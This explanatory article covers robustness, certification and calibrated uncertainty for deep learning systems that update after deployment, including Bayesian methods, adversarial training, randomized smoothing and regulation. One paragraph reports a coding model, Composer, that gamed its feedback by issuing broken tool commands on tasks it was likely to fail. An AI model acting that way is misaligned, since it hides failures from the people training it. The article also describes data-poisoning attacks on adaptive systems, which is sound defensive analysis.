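# Robustness and calibrated uncertainty in deep learning systems that keep adapting

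## Neural networks that keep changing after deployment

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by fitting the function to examples. In most products the fitting stops before release, so the network in use is the one the developers tested. An adaptive system is a deployed model whose weights, thresholds or stored context keep changing in response to the data it receives. Developers build such systems because conditions change after release, as when hospitals admit different patients, users ask about new things, or cameras get dirty. But an update can also make a system worse, and often nobody notices, because the correct answers needed to check its outputs arrive late or not at all.

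Robustness and calibration would both help networks that keep changing after deployment. Robustness means, roughly, that performance holds up when conditions differ from those of training. Calibration means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Bayesian deep learning, a long-running research programme, aims to provide both with the same mathematics. Whether it succeeds depends a good deal on what has changed in the data and what the system can observe.

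### Outputs as probabilities

Take a network that sorts photographs into three classes. From an image $x$ and its weights $\theta$ it computes one score per class, $f_k(x;\theta)$. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(y=k \mid x,\theta) = \frac{\exp f_k(x;\theta)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x;\theta)}$$

The softmax function converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, write an adapting classifier in the same form but add a time index to the weights, $\theta_t$, because they may change over time.

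Training uses images whose correct class, the label, somebody has already supplied. The developers look for weights that make the average negative log-probability of those labels small:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n,\theta)$$

If the correct class in the example above is the one with probability 0.67, the image adds 0.41 to the sum. If it is the one with probability 0.09, the image adds 2.41, so confident mistakes add the most. An optimisation program computes which small change to each weight would lower $L$, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times.

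$L$ is computed only on images in the training set. The softmax outputs add up to one for any input, even a photograph that belongs to none of the three classes. They have the form of probabilities, but only measurement can show whether predictions made at 0.67 are correct about two-thirds of the time.

### Three ways for the data to change

Statisticians treat the training examples as draws from a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels, $p(x,y)$. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and other inputs are called out-of-distribution. When the distribution keeps changing during use, the incoming data form a non-stationary stream.

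In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then run at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is unchanged, but the images have brightness and contrast values that the training set hardly covered.

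Under label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays of which 0.1% showed the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, then in January it flags 5%. The classifier has not changed, so the patient population must have. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is even higher than 5%, because the classifier's predictions still reflect the low rate of pneumonia in its training data.

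To see how the correction works, suppose the classifier catches 60% of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm on 0.05% of everyone else. At a true rate of 0.1%, it flags about 0.11% of patients, as it did in the autumn. When it flags 5%, the true rate $\pi$ must satisfy $0.6\pi + 0.0005(1-\pi) = 0.05$, which gives about 8.3%. Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of classes, using a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for another. The method needs no new labels, but the training data must include examples of every class that turns up later, and pneumonia must look the same on an X-ray as it did before.

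That last condition matters because the 5% figure alone does not show which kind of shift took place. If January had brought a covariate shift instead, a given X-ray would indicate the same probability of disease as it did in August, so the classifier's probabilities would need no correction for prevalence. Lipton and colleagues point out that nobody can correct the model from unlabelled data without some assumption about how $p(x,y)$ changes.

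A concept shift changes the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, even where the inputs look the same. The standard example comes from the University of Michigan's hospital, which used a model from the software company Epic Systems to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) reports that Covid-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

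*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared a sepsis model's alerts in the weeks before and after the first Covid-19 case in each health system. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and alerts per day rose by 43%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Part of the rise in the share came from a change in the model's inputs, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it shows that the output changed but not how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

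### How a deployed system adapts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) represents every kind of adaptation as $\theta_k = \mathcal{U}_k(\theta_{k-1}, \mathcal{D}_k)$. Here $\theta$ is the whole state of the system, $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the new data, and $\mathcal{U}_k$ is any update rule, whether it alters weights, edits instructions, writes to a memory or does nothing. In practice, the methods differ most in what $\mathcal{D}_k$ contains and when it arrives.

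**Retraining on labelled feedback** uses inputs paired with judgements of the system's answers, which arrive after it has answered. In medicine this can mean waiting for a diagnosis, while in software the wait can be short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor updates its code-writing model, Composer. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs the result through test suites before release. The cycle takes about five hours, and users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit.

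Such feedback is a proxy for the truth, and a model can learn to exploit the difference between the two. Cursor's engineers at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting the broken commands as failures. They also report that the whole procedure produced a modest gain in a comparison on live users, raising the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code by 2.28%.

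**Updating on unlabelled inputs.** In test-time adaptation, the system updates itself using only the inputs it has to predict on, which usually arrive in small batches, and it never receives the true labels. Most methods update on a batch before predicting on it. Corrales and Ríos Insua defend this on the grounds that the new inputs carry information about current conditions without revealing any labels. The methods typically adjust a small set of weights to make the network's outputs more confident. This assumes that the original network's boundaries between classes are already nearly right, which may be true of a vision model at dusk but probably was not true of the sepsis model in April 2020.

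**Adjusting only a threshold.** In the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, the sepsis model raised an alert at a score of 6. A hospital could change that threshold without changing the model's weights, based on either the number of recent alerts, which it knows immediately, or a review of which alerts were correct, which it knows later. This takes little effort and is easy to reverse, but it does very little. Raising the threshold removes the lowest-scoring alerts without changing how the model ranks patients, so it cannot help if the relationship between fever and sepsis is no longer the one the model learned.

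**Reading new context or memory.** A large language model with fixed weights can still behave differently when the text it works from changes. That text may hold a user's correction, a retrieved document or notes from an earlier task, and it takes effect at the next query. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, knowledge in weights is quick to consult but hard to audit, while external memory adds overhead to each query but people can inspect it and, in principle, undo it. As a store grows, however, an old entry can rank so low in the search results that the model never retrieves it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls functional forgetting.

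A system with fixed weights can also lose what it has gained. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports a test in which Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, was given three tasks in sequence. A method that rewrites the model's instructions raised performance on financial questions by almost 40% during that task, but nearly all of the gain vanished once the method moved on to biology.

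Benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one particular set of weights, so an operator who updates a released model loses its certification even if the update doesn't reduce accuracy. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this loss matters more than the cost of computing. A model that uses external memory formally avoids the problem because its weights stay the same, but its behaviour still changes from what was evaluated.

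### Bayes' rule on a coin

The Bayesian approach to all this starts from a rule for revising probabilities in the light of data. Let $\theta$ be the unknown chance that a coin lands heads. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$ before any flips. The likelihood, $p(D \mid \theta)$, is the probability of the observed flips $D$ if $\theta$ were the true value. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to get the posterior, the distribution after the flips:

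$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator only makes the total come to one.

A uniform prior treats every bias $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If ten flips give 7 heads, the likelihood is proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, and the posterior has the same shape because the prior is flat. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is always $(\text{heads}+1)/(\text{flips}+2)$, which here is 8/12, or about 0.67. This is slightly closer to a half than the raw frequency of 0.7. It is also the probability of heads on the next flip, because it averages over every possible bias, weighted by posterior probability. The posterior standard deviation, about 0.13, measures the uncertainty that remains after ten flips.

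That posterior is the prior for the next flips. If ten more give 4 heads, the mean moves to 12/22, or about 0.55, the same result as a single calculation on all 20 flips with 11 heads. The old flips are no longer needed, since the posterior already contains all their information about $\theta$. This is very useful for a system that learns from a stream and cannot store or revisit all its data.

Bayesian updating of a coin's probability of heads, $\theta$, can fail if the model assumes that $\theta$ is fixed. Suppose 1,000 flips give 700 heads, and the coin is then replaced with one that lands heads 30% of the time. After 100 flips of the new coin, 30 of them heads, the posterior mean is 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.014, so the true value is about 25 standard deviations away. The arithmetic is correct, but the stated uncertainty is useless because the model doesn't allow for a change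 of coin. Corrales and Ríos Insua add a rule for how $\theta$ may drift between observations, $p(\theta_t \mid \theta_{t-1})$, and apply it to each posterior before using the result as the next prior. This requires someone to choose how fast $\theta$ drifts.

### The Bayesian programme

For a neural network, the unknowns are the weights rather than the bias of a coin. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that softmax assigns to the training labels, and ordinary training minimises its negative logarithm, averaged over examples. This gives one good setting of the weights, whereas a Bayesian network keeps a distribution over many settings and averages their predictions.

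In *Robust and Adaptive Deep Learning via Bayesian Principles* (2023), Yingzhen Li of Imperial College London claims that Bayesian principles make neural networks both robust and adaptive. The paper is a one-page summary of a talk in the New Faculty Highlights programme of AAAI-23, a large conference on artificial intelligence. Li argues that fields such as healthcare and finance need models that cope with conditions drastically different from those in training, and that accurate uncertainty estimates make three applications possible.

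One problem is making robust predictions. Exact posteriors over network weights are infeasible to compute, and the usual approximations are overconfident. Li and a co-author therefore devised a family of approximations with a setting that makes the uncertainty estimates more optimistic or more conservative. Later work used these approximations to resist and detect inputs that an attacker has altered to cause errors.

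Continual learning means training on data that arrive in sequence without retraining on everything that came before. A Bayesian method for this uses the posterior from past tasks as the prior for the next one, which keeps the weights from changing drastically.

*Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier et al., 2022) describes a way to repair failures found after deployment without retraining from scratch. The method first updates the posterior on a set of cases the model got wrong. It uses the result to find training examples whose removal would have improved the predictions on those cases, then removes their influence from the original posterior.

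Li writes as an advocate, and the evidence comes from separate papers on separate applications, all co-authored by Li. Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues, who also support the approach, admit at the start of *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) that Bayesian methods "are impractical and rarely match the performance of standard methods". They then report a version that performs about as well as a standard optimiser on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and gives well-calibrated probabilities.

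Replacing outdated knowledge may turn out to be harder than supplying the resources these methods need. Li asks a continual learner to do well on every task in its history, so adapting means adding new knowledge without losing the old. But the sepsis model needed to lose its old interpretation of fever, which had become wrong, and a prior that protects past learning would have protected that too. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found the same tension in language models using non-Bayesian methods. Methods that pull a model towards its own earlier predictions accumulated knowledge steadily across new domains but struggled to replace outdated facts.

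## What robustness means and what an update does to it

A claim that a system is robust means little unless it specifies which changes the system must withstand and how much performance it may lose. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) defines a deployed model as robust if changes from a specified set do not push its performance below a permitted level. The permitted loss should be much smaller for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter.

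Researchers have made that definition specific in at least four ways, and a network can do well on one while scoring zero on another. All four describe a network with one particular set of weights, so they are awkward to apply to a system that keeps changing its weights.

### Four notions of robustness

Worst-case robustness, which most papers call adversarial robustness, concerns an attacker who may alter an input slightly. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the pixels of an image $x$, and its size $\|\delta\|$ may not exceed a budget $\epsilon$. The permitted perturbations form a ball around the image. If $\hat y(x)$ is the class to which the network gives the highest probability, the worst-case robust accuracy is the share of images that the network gets right everywhere in the ball:

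$$R_{\text{worst}}(\epsilon)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\hat y(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\big]$$

One bad $\delta$ makes an image count as a failure. Researchers usually measure the size of $\delta$ either by the largest change to any pixel (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) or by the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the $\ell_2$ norm).

Probabilistic robustness replaces the attacker with chance. The perturbation comes from a stated distribution, such as uniform noise within the ball, and the measure is how often the answer stays correct:

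$$R_{\text{prob}}(x,\epsilon)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[\hat y(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, prefers this measure for systems that face no attacker, because safety engineers try to keep the risk of failure acceptably low and rarely need it to be zero. The result depends on the chosen distribution, though, and independent noise on every pixel is a poor model of a dirty camera lens.

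For changes like that, Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed corruption robustness in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They take a set $C$ of corruptions $c$, such as fog, blur or low contrast, and average the accuracy over all of them:

$$R_{\text{corr}}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\hat y(c(x))=y\big]\Big]$$

Fog can change every pixel by far more than an adversarial attack is allowed to, but it isn't designed to fool a particular network. The ImageNet-C benchmark measures accuracy under 75 such corruptions, applied to ImageNet photographs. Accuracy under a natural shift, such as a move to a different hospital, is the same kind of measurement, but uses real data instead of simulated corruptions.

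Distributionally robust optimisation is a way of training as well as a standard. The developers choose a set $\mathcal U$ of distributions that the system might meet, and look for the weights that do best on the worst of them. With $\ell(x,y;\theta)=-\log p(y\mid x,\theta)$ as the loss on one example, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

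Suppose a vision model is right on 95% of daytime images and 70% of night images, and 90% of the training images show daytime. Its average accuracy is 92.5%. If $\mathcal U$ contains every mixture of day and night images in which at most half are night images, the worst case is 82.5%. If it contains every possible mixture, the worst case is 70%. Training against the worst case gives more weight to night images. A small $\mathcal U$ may leave out the shift that happens, while a very large one reduces accuracy by training the model for conditions that never arise. Worst-case robustness is the special case in which $\mathcal U$ contains every distribution that an attacker could produce by moving each image by at most $\epsilon$.

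### A model that passes one test and fails another

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained 229 networks with different methods and measured several kinds of robustness on each. The results below are for ResNet-18, a small network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The random noise was uniform with a radius of 0.03, on pixel values from 0 to 1. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks that search for the worst perturbation in a small ball.

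| Training method | Unmodified images | Random noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| On images with random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| On the worst of several random perturbations | 89.91% | 98.67% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The noise column covers only images that the network classifies correctly before noise is added, while the AutoAttack column covers all images. The ordinary network would pass almost any test of random noise at this level, but AutoAttack found a successful perturbation for essentially every image.

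The third method in the table minimises conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst share of random perturbations. This is distributionally robust optimisation with a set $\mathcal U$ whose distributions can put extra weight on difficult perturbations, up to a limit. The method gave no protection against AutoAttack. The same network appeared 41.79% robust under a weaker ten-step attack, so an operator who used only that attack would have overestimated its robustness.

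Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain with a linear model how an image can be safe from noise and still very close to an error. The boundary between two classes is then a flat plane. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ pushes the image across that plane with probability $\mu$, the distance to the plane is

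$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ gives a distance of 0.23 to the nearest error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy lies $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.54, from the original, more than 20 times as far. Random noise is spread over 3,072 directions, so hardly any of it points toward the boundary, whereas an attacker moves straight toward it. The distances Ford and colleagues measured in real networks were close to those the linear formula predicts.

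They concluded that research on attacks and research on corruptions address essentially the same problem. Their own results only partly support this. An adversarially trained network did better than an ordinary one on the corruption benchmark overall, but under the most severe loss of contrast it scored 55.3%, against 85.7% for the ordinary network. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports the same weakness on ImageNet-C, especially for fog and contrast. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) fairly objects that earlier comparisons used published robust models without adjusting the radius used in their training. A better radius might well reduce the damage, but the developer would then be choosing it for corruptions rather than for the attack it was meant to stop.

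### Adversarial training, step by step

The adversarial training in the last row of the table solves another min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's task. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so the usual method, projected gradient descent, approximates it. The program starts at a random point in the ball and computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss. It moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss and pulls back any change that exceeds the budget. After several rounds, the image looks almost the same as the original but produces a high loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on these altered images with their correct labels. The program then repeats the search, because the new weights have new weak points. In the PRBench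 comparison, this procedure increased the time for each pass over the training data from 3 seconds to 30.

Always training on the hardest image in the ball may be excessive for a system that faces only random disturbances. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) propose drawing several adversarial images and weighting each by $\exp(-c\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is its loss, so that those with the highest loss count least. With $c=1$, two images with losses of 0.5 and 2.5 get normalized weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

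Their justification is a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which follows from a short argument. If a network misclassifies an image, some wrong class has at least as much probability as the right one, so the right class has probability at most one half and the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The chance of an error under random noise therefore cannot exceed the average loss under that noise divided by 0.69. For example, an average loss of 0.05 limits the chance of an error to about 7%. The bound applies only to random noise, because an attacker can choose a perturbation whose loss is well above the average.

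Developers may not need such special methods. In most of the PRBench experiments, plain adversarial training made models more resistant to random noise than the methods designed for that purpose did, although it also reduced accuracy on unmodified images more.

### Robust accuracy and its price in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. An adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10, and the top entry now scores 73.71%. The records below all date from 2023 or 2024, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no newer model on the leaderboard in July 2026. The last column gives Bunzel's estimate of how much less accurate the robust models are, on average, than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design on unmodified images.

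| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unmodified images | Average cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.67% | 75.22% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points |

All of these figures may be too high or too low. MeanSparse appeared to reach 75.28% on CIFAR-10, but a different attack reduced that to 73.10%. The ImageNet record comes from the same method, so it may also be a little high. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), however, reports beating the earlier ImageNet record by 11.4 points with a much larger training set, which suggests that the leaderboard lags behind the best published results.

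Estimates of how much accuracy robust models lose depend on which models are compared. Bunzel had no exact ordinary counterpart for about half of the 186 models and used a related design instead. The average gap ranges from 4 to 14 points across the study's four tests when only exact matches are included, and from 3.5 to 17.5 points when all the models are. The best robust CIFAR-10 model is only about one point less accurate than the ordinary network on the same leaderboard (94.78%), but it is much larger and was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. Larger networks and more data therefore seem able to recover most of the lost accuracy on an easy task, but the best robust models are still far behind on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

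### Randomised smoothing and the certified radius

AutoAttack can show that a network is vulnerable, but a failed attack does not prove that a stronger one would fail too. Randomised smoothing gives a proof. The idea is to answer with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. From any base classifier $f$, one builds a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the class $f$ would choose most often after adding Gaussian noise:

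$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move $x$ without changing the vote. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning class under the noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ size below

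$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

With noise of $\sigma=0.25$ and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is $-1.28$, so the radius is $0.125\times 2.56$, or about 0.32. Within that radius, an attacker could change a single pixel by about 82 of the 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by about 8 levels each, without changing the answer.

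The proof for two classes asks how bad $f$ could possibly be, given only that it picks the winning class on 90% of the noisy copies. An attacker who moves the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of copies with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, so that the cloud moves directly towards it. After the move, this worst $f$ still picks the winning class with probability

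$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

For a perturbation of 0.2 this is about 0.69, still a majority. It falls to one half at a perturbation of 0.32, where the guarantee ends. The worst case is the linear model that Ford and colleagues used, and the radius equals their distance to the boundary. The two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Zhao stresses that the method certifies worst-case robustness even though it uses random noise.

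Nobody knows $p_A$ exactly, so the operator estimates it by running $f$ on many noisy copies and then uses a cautious lower limit. If 900 of 1,000 copies give the same class, the 99.9% lower confidence limit on $p_A$ is about 0.87 and the radius shrinks to about 0.28. A larger $\sigma$ allows a larger radius, but the added noise hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, using a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of unmodified images. At a radius of 3.0, the two figures fell to 12% and 44%.

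### What an update does to the guarantee

Both probabilities in the radius formula belong to one base classifier $f$, and so to one set of weights. The proof assumes nothing about how $f$ works inside, but it requires $f$ to stay the same. This makes it easy to calculate the loss of certification that *In-Cell Learning* warned about.

Suppose an update leaves the answer for an image unchanged but switches the class on some of its noisy copies. If it switches a share $\eta$ of them, the probability of the winning class can fall from $p_A$ to $p_A-\eta$. With two classes, the radius that remains certain is

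$$R'=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A-\eta)$$

For $p_A=0.9$ and $\eta=0.1$, the certified radius drops from 0.32 to 0.21. An image that had a guarantee against perturbations of size 0.3 loses it, although the network's prediction and accuracy have not changed. At $\eta=0.4$, no guarantee remains. An operator who knew $\eta$ for each image could keep a weaker certificate, but estimating $\eta$ takes a fresh set of noisy copies, which is the same work as certifying again.

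*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time needed for prediction and certification as the main weakness of randomized smoothing. With 1,000 copies per image, certifying a test set of 10,000 images means running the network ten million times. A company that releases a new version every few hours or weeks could perhaps repeat this for each version, but a system that updates after every small batch could not.

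Test-time adaptation creates a further problem, because the input changes the weights. The theorem compares the outputs of one function at $x$ and at $x+\delta$. If the system updates on its input before predicting, an altered image produces different weights from the original, so the two outputs come from different functions and the theorem no longer applies. One could instead treat the update and prediction together as a single function and smooth that. The theorem would then apply if the starting weights and the rest of the batch stayed fixed, but the system would have to repeat the update for every noisy copy.

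An update can also undo the effect of adversarial training, which provides no certificate. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the average loss on the new, unmodified examples, and its objective does not cover the other points in the ball around each one. Accuracy on unmodified images may even rise while robustness falls, so an operator who watches only accuracy would approve the update.

Using the min-max objective for each update would address this directly, but training took about ten times as long in the PRBench example. It also requires a lot of data. The adversarially trained network in that comparison was 25 percentage points more robust on its training images than on test images, and updating on a small batch of recent data would probably widen such a gap.

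Researchers have begun to work on preserving robustness through a series of updates. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, describes a 2025 method by Dai and colleagues that retrains a model as new types of attack appear. The method adds a penalty on the logits, the scores that the network computes before softmax. This kind of penalty can limit how far an attack moves the scores, even when the final answer does not change. The method addresses a changing set of attacks, but an adaptive system also has to handle changing data.

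### Attacks through the update data

An attacker who can influence the data used for updating doesn't need to keep changes to an input within any norm ball. For example, a bank might flag the 1% of transactions with the highest fraud scores and recalculate the threshold from the last 10,000. A criminal sends 100 harmless transactions that look extremely suspicious. These fill the whole quota, the threshold rises to their level, and a fraudulent transaction with a slightly lower score passes. The network's weights have not changed and nobody has disguised the fraud, so neither adversarial training nor a certificate for the network would have helped.

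Attackers can also corrupt systems that learn from labelled feedback by submitting false labels, and systems that adapt at test time by placing hostile inputs in a batch. Such attacks are called data poisoning. Developers of fixed models worry about it too, but they can inspect a training set before they use it. An adaptive system collects its data from its users, some of whom may have reasons to supply misleading data.

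### How regulators handle systems that change

Regulators normally assess a product before allowing its sale, which assumes that the product will not change afterwards. But the first definition in the European Union's AI Act, in Article 3, describes an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that the definition also covers models with fixed weights.

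Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and keep it throughout their life cycle. It sets no numerical level. For systems that continue to learn after release, developers must remove or reduce the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples.

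A sepsis model that retrains on hospital records can create a feedback loop. The model flags a patient, doctors give antibiotics early, and the patient never develops sepsis, so the record looks like a false alarm. After enough such cases, the retrained model stops flagging the kind of patients its warnings had helped. An outlier filter would not catch this, because every record is accurate.

Under Article 43, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

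The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same idea to medical devices in more detail. A significant change to an approved device normally requires a new application. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application and then make the planned changes without applying again. In its final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the retraining data, the tests a new version must pass, and the release procedure. The manufacturer must also state whether updates happen automatically and whether every device receives the same one.

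Such a plan suits scheduled retraining, where the manufacturer can test each new version before any patient depends on it. It handles unanticipated changes poorly; a plan written for the sepsis model in 2019 is unlikely to have mentioned a pandemic. It also suits test-time adaptation poorly, because the model updates and predicts on the same batch, which leaves no time to test the update. A manufacturer could ask for approval of the update rule itself, with limits on how far it may move the weights or the threshold. It would then have to show that the device performs acceptably in every state within those limits, which is much harder than testing one set of weights.

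## What calibrated uncertainty means and how it is measured

No system performs acceptably on every input after every update, so operators need to know which answers to doubt. A network's confidence helps them only if it matches how often the network is right. Statisticians define this match in several ways, and a network can meet a weak definition but not the one that matters for a given decision.

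### One class or all of them

A classifier gives a probability to every class, but most studies of calibration look only at the largest. Let $\hat Y$ be the class with the highest probability and $\hat P$ that probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\Pr(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

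Of all predictions made at 0.8, for example, 80% should be right. This is top-class calibration. Full calibration, which Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) use in *CalArena*, a large comparison of calibration methods, covers the whole list of probabilities $f(X)$:

$$\Pr(Y = k \mid f(X)) = f(X)_k \quad \text{for every class } k$$

Suppose a network classifies skin photographs as moles, other benign growths or melanomas, and gives these classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on each of 100 images. Of these images, 60 show moles, 10 show other benign growths and 30 show melanomas. Top-class calibration is perfect, because the network answered "mole" with 60% confidence every time and was right 60 times. But melanoma was three times as common as the network predicted, and a doctor who ordered a biopsy whenever the network's probability of melanoma exceeded 20% would have ordered none.

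### Expected calibration error and its bins

Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so a test set rarely contains enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to measure their accuracy. The usual solution is to sort the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its share of the predictions:

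$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model makes 200 predictions, 100 with confidence 0.9 and 100 with confidence 0.6. If 80 of those at 0.9 are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.10. If 60 of those at 0.6 are right, there is no gap. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5\times 0.10 + 0.5\times 0 = 0.05$.

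If 70 of the predictions at 0.6 had been right, the network would be overconfident by 0.10 in one bin and underconfident by 0.10 in the other, and the ECE would be 0.10. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, and the ECE would be zero. Wide bins let errors in opposite directions cancel. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, binning can hide miscalibration but not exaggerate it when the data are unlimited.

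With limited data, narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated network makes ten predictions at 0.8, it will often get seven or nine right, and chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10 between accuracy and confidence. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, the gap shrinks to about 0.01. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that binned ECE is therefore above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* cites a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the number of predictions, so a test set eight times as large has twice as many bins.

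According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the most common way to estimate calibration error was with 15 bins of equal width, although bins with equal numbers of predictions give a less biased estimate. Modern networks tend to be very confident, so most of their predictions fall into the last few equal-width bins, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out, and the other bins have little effect on the estimate.

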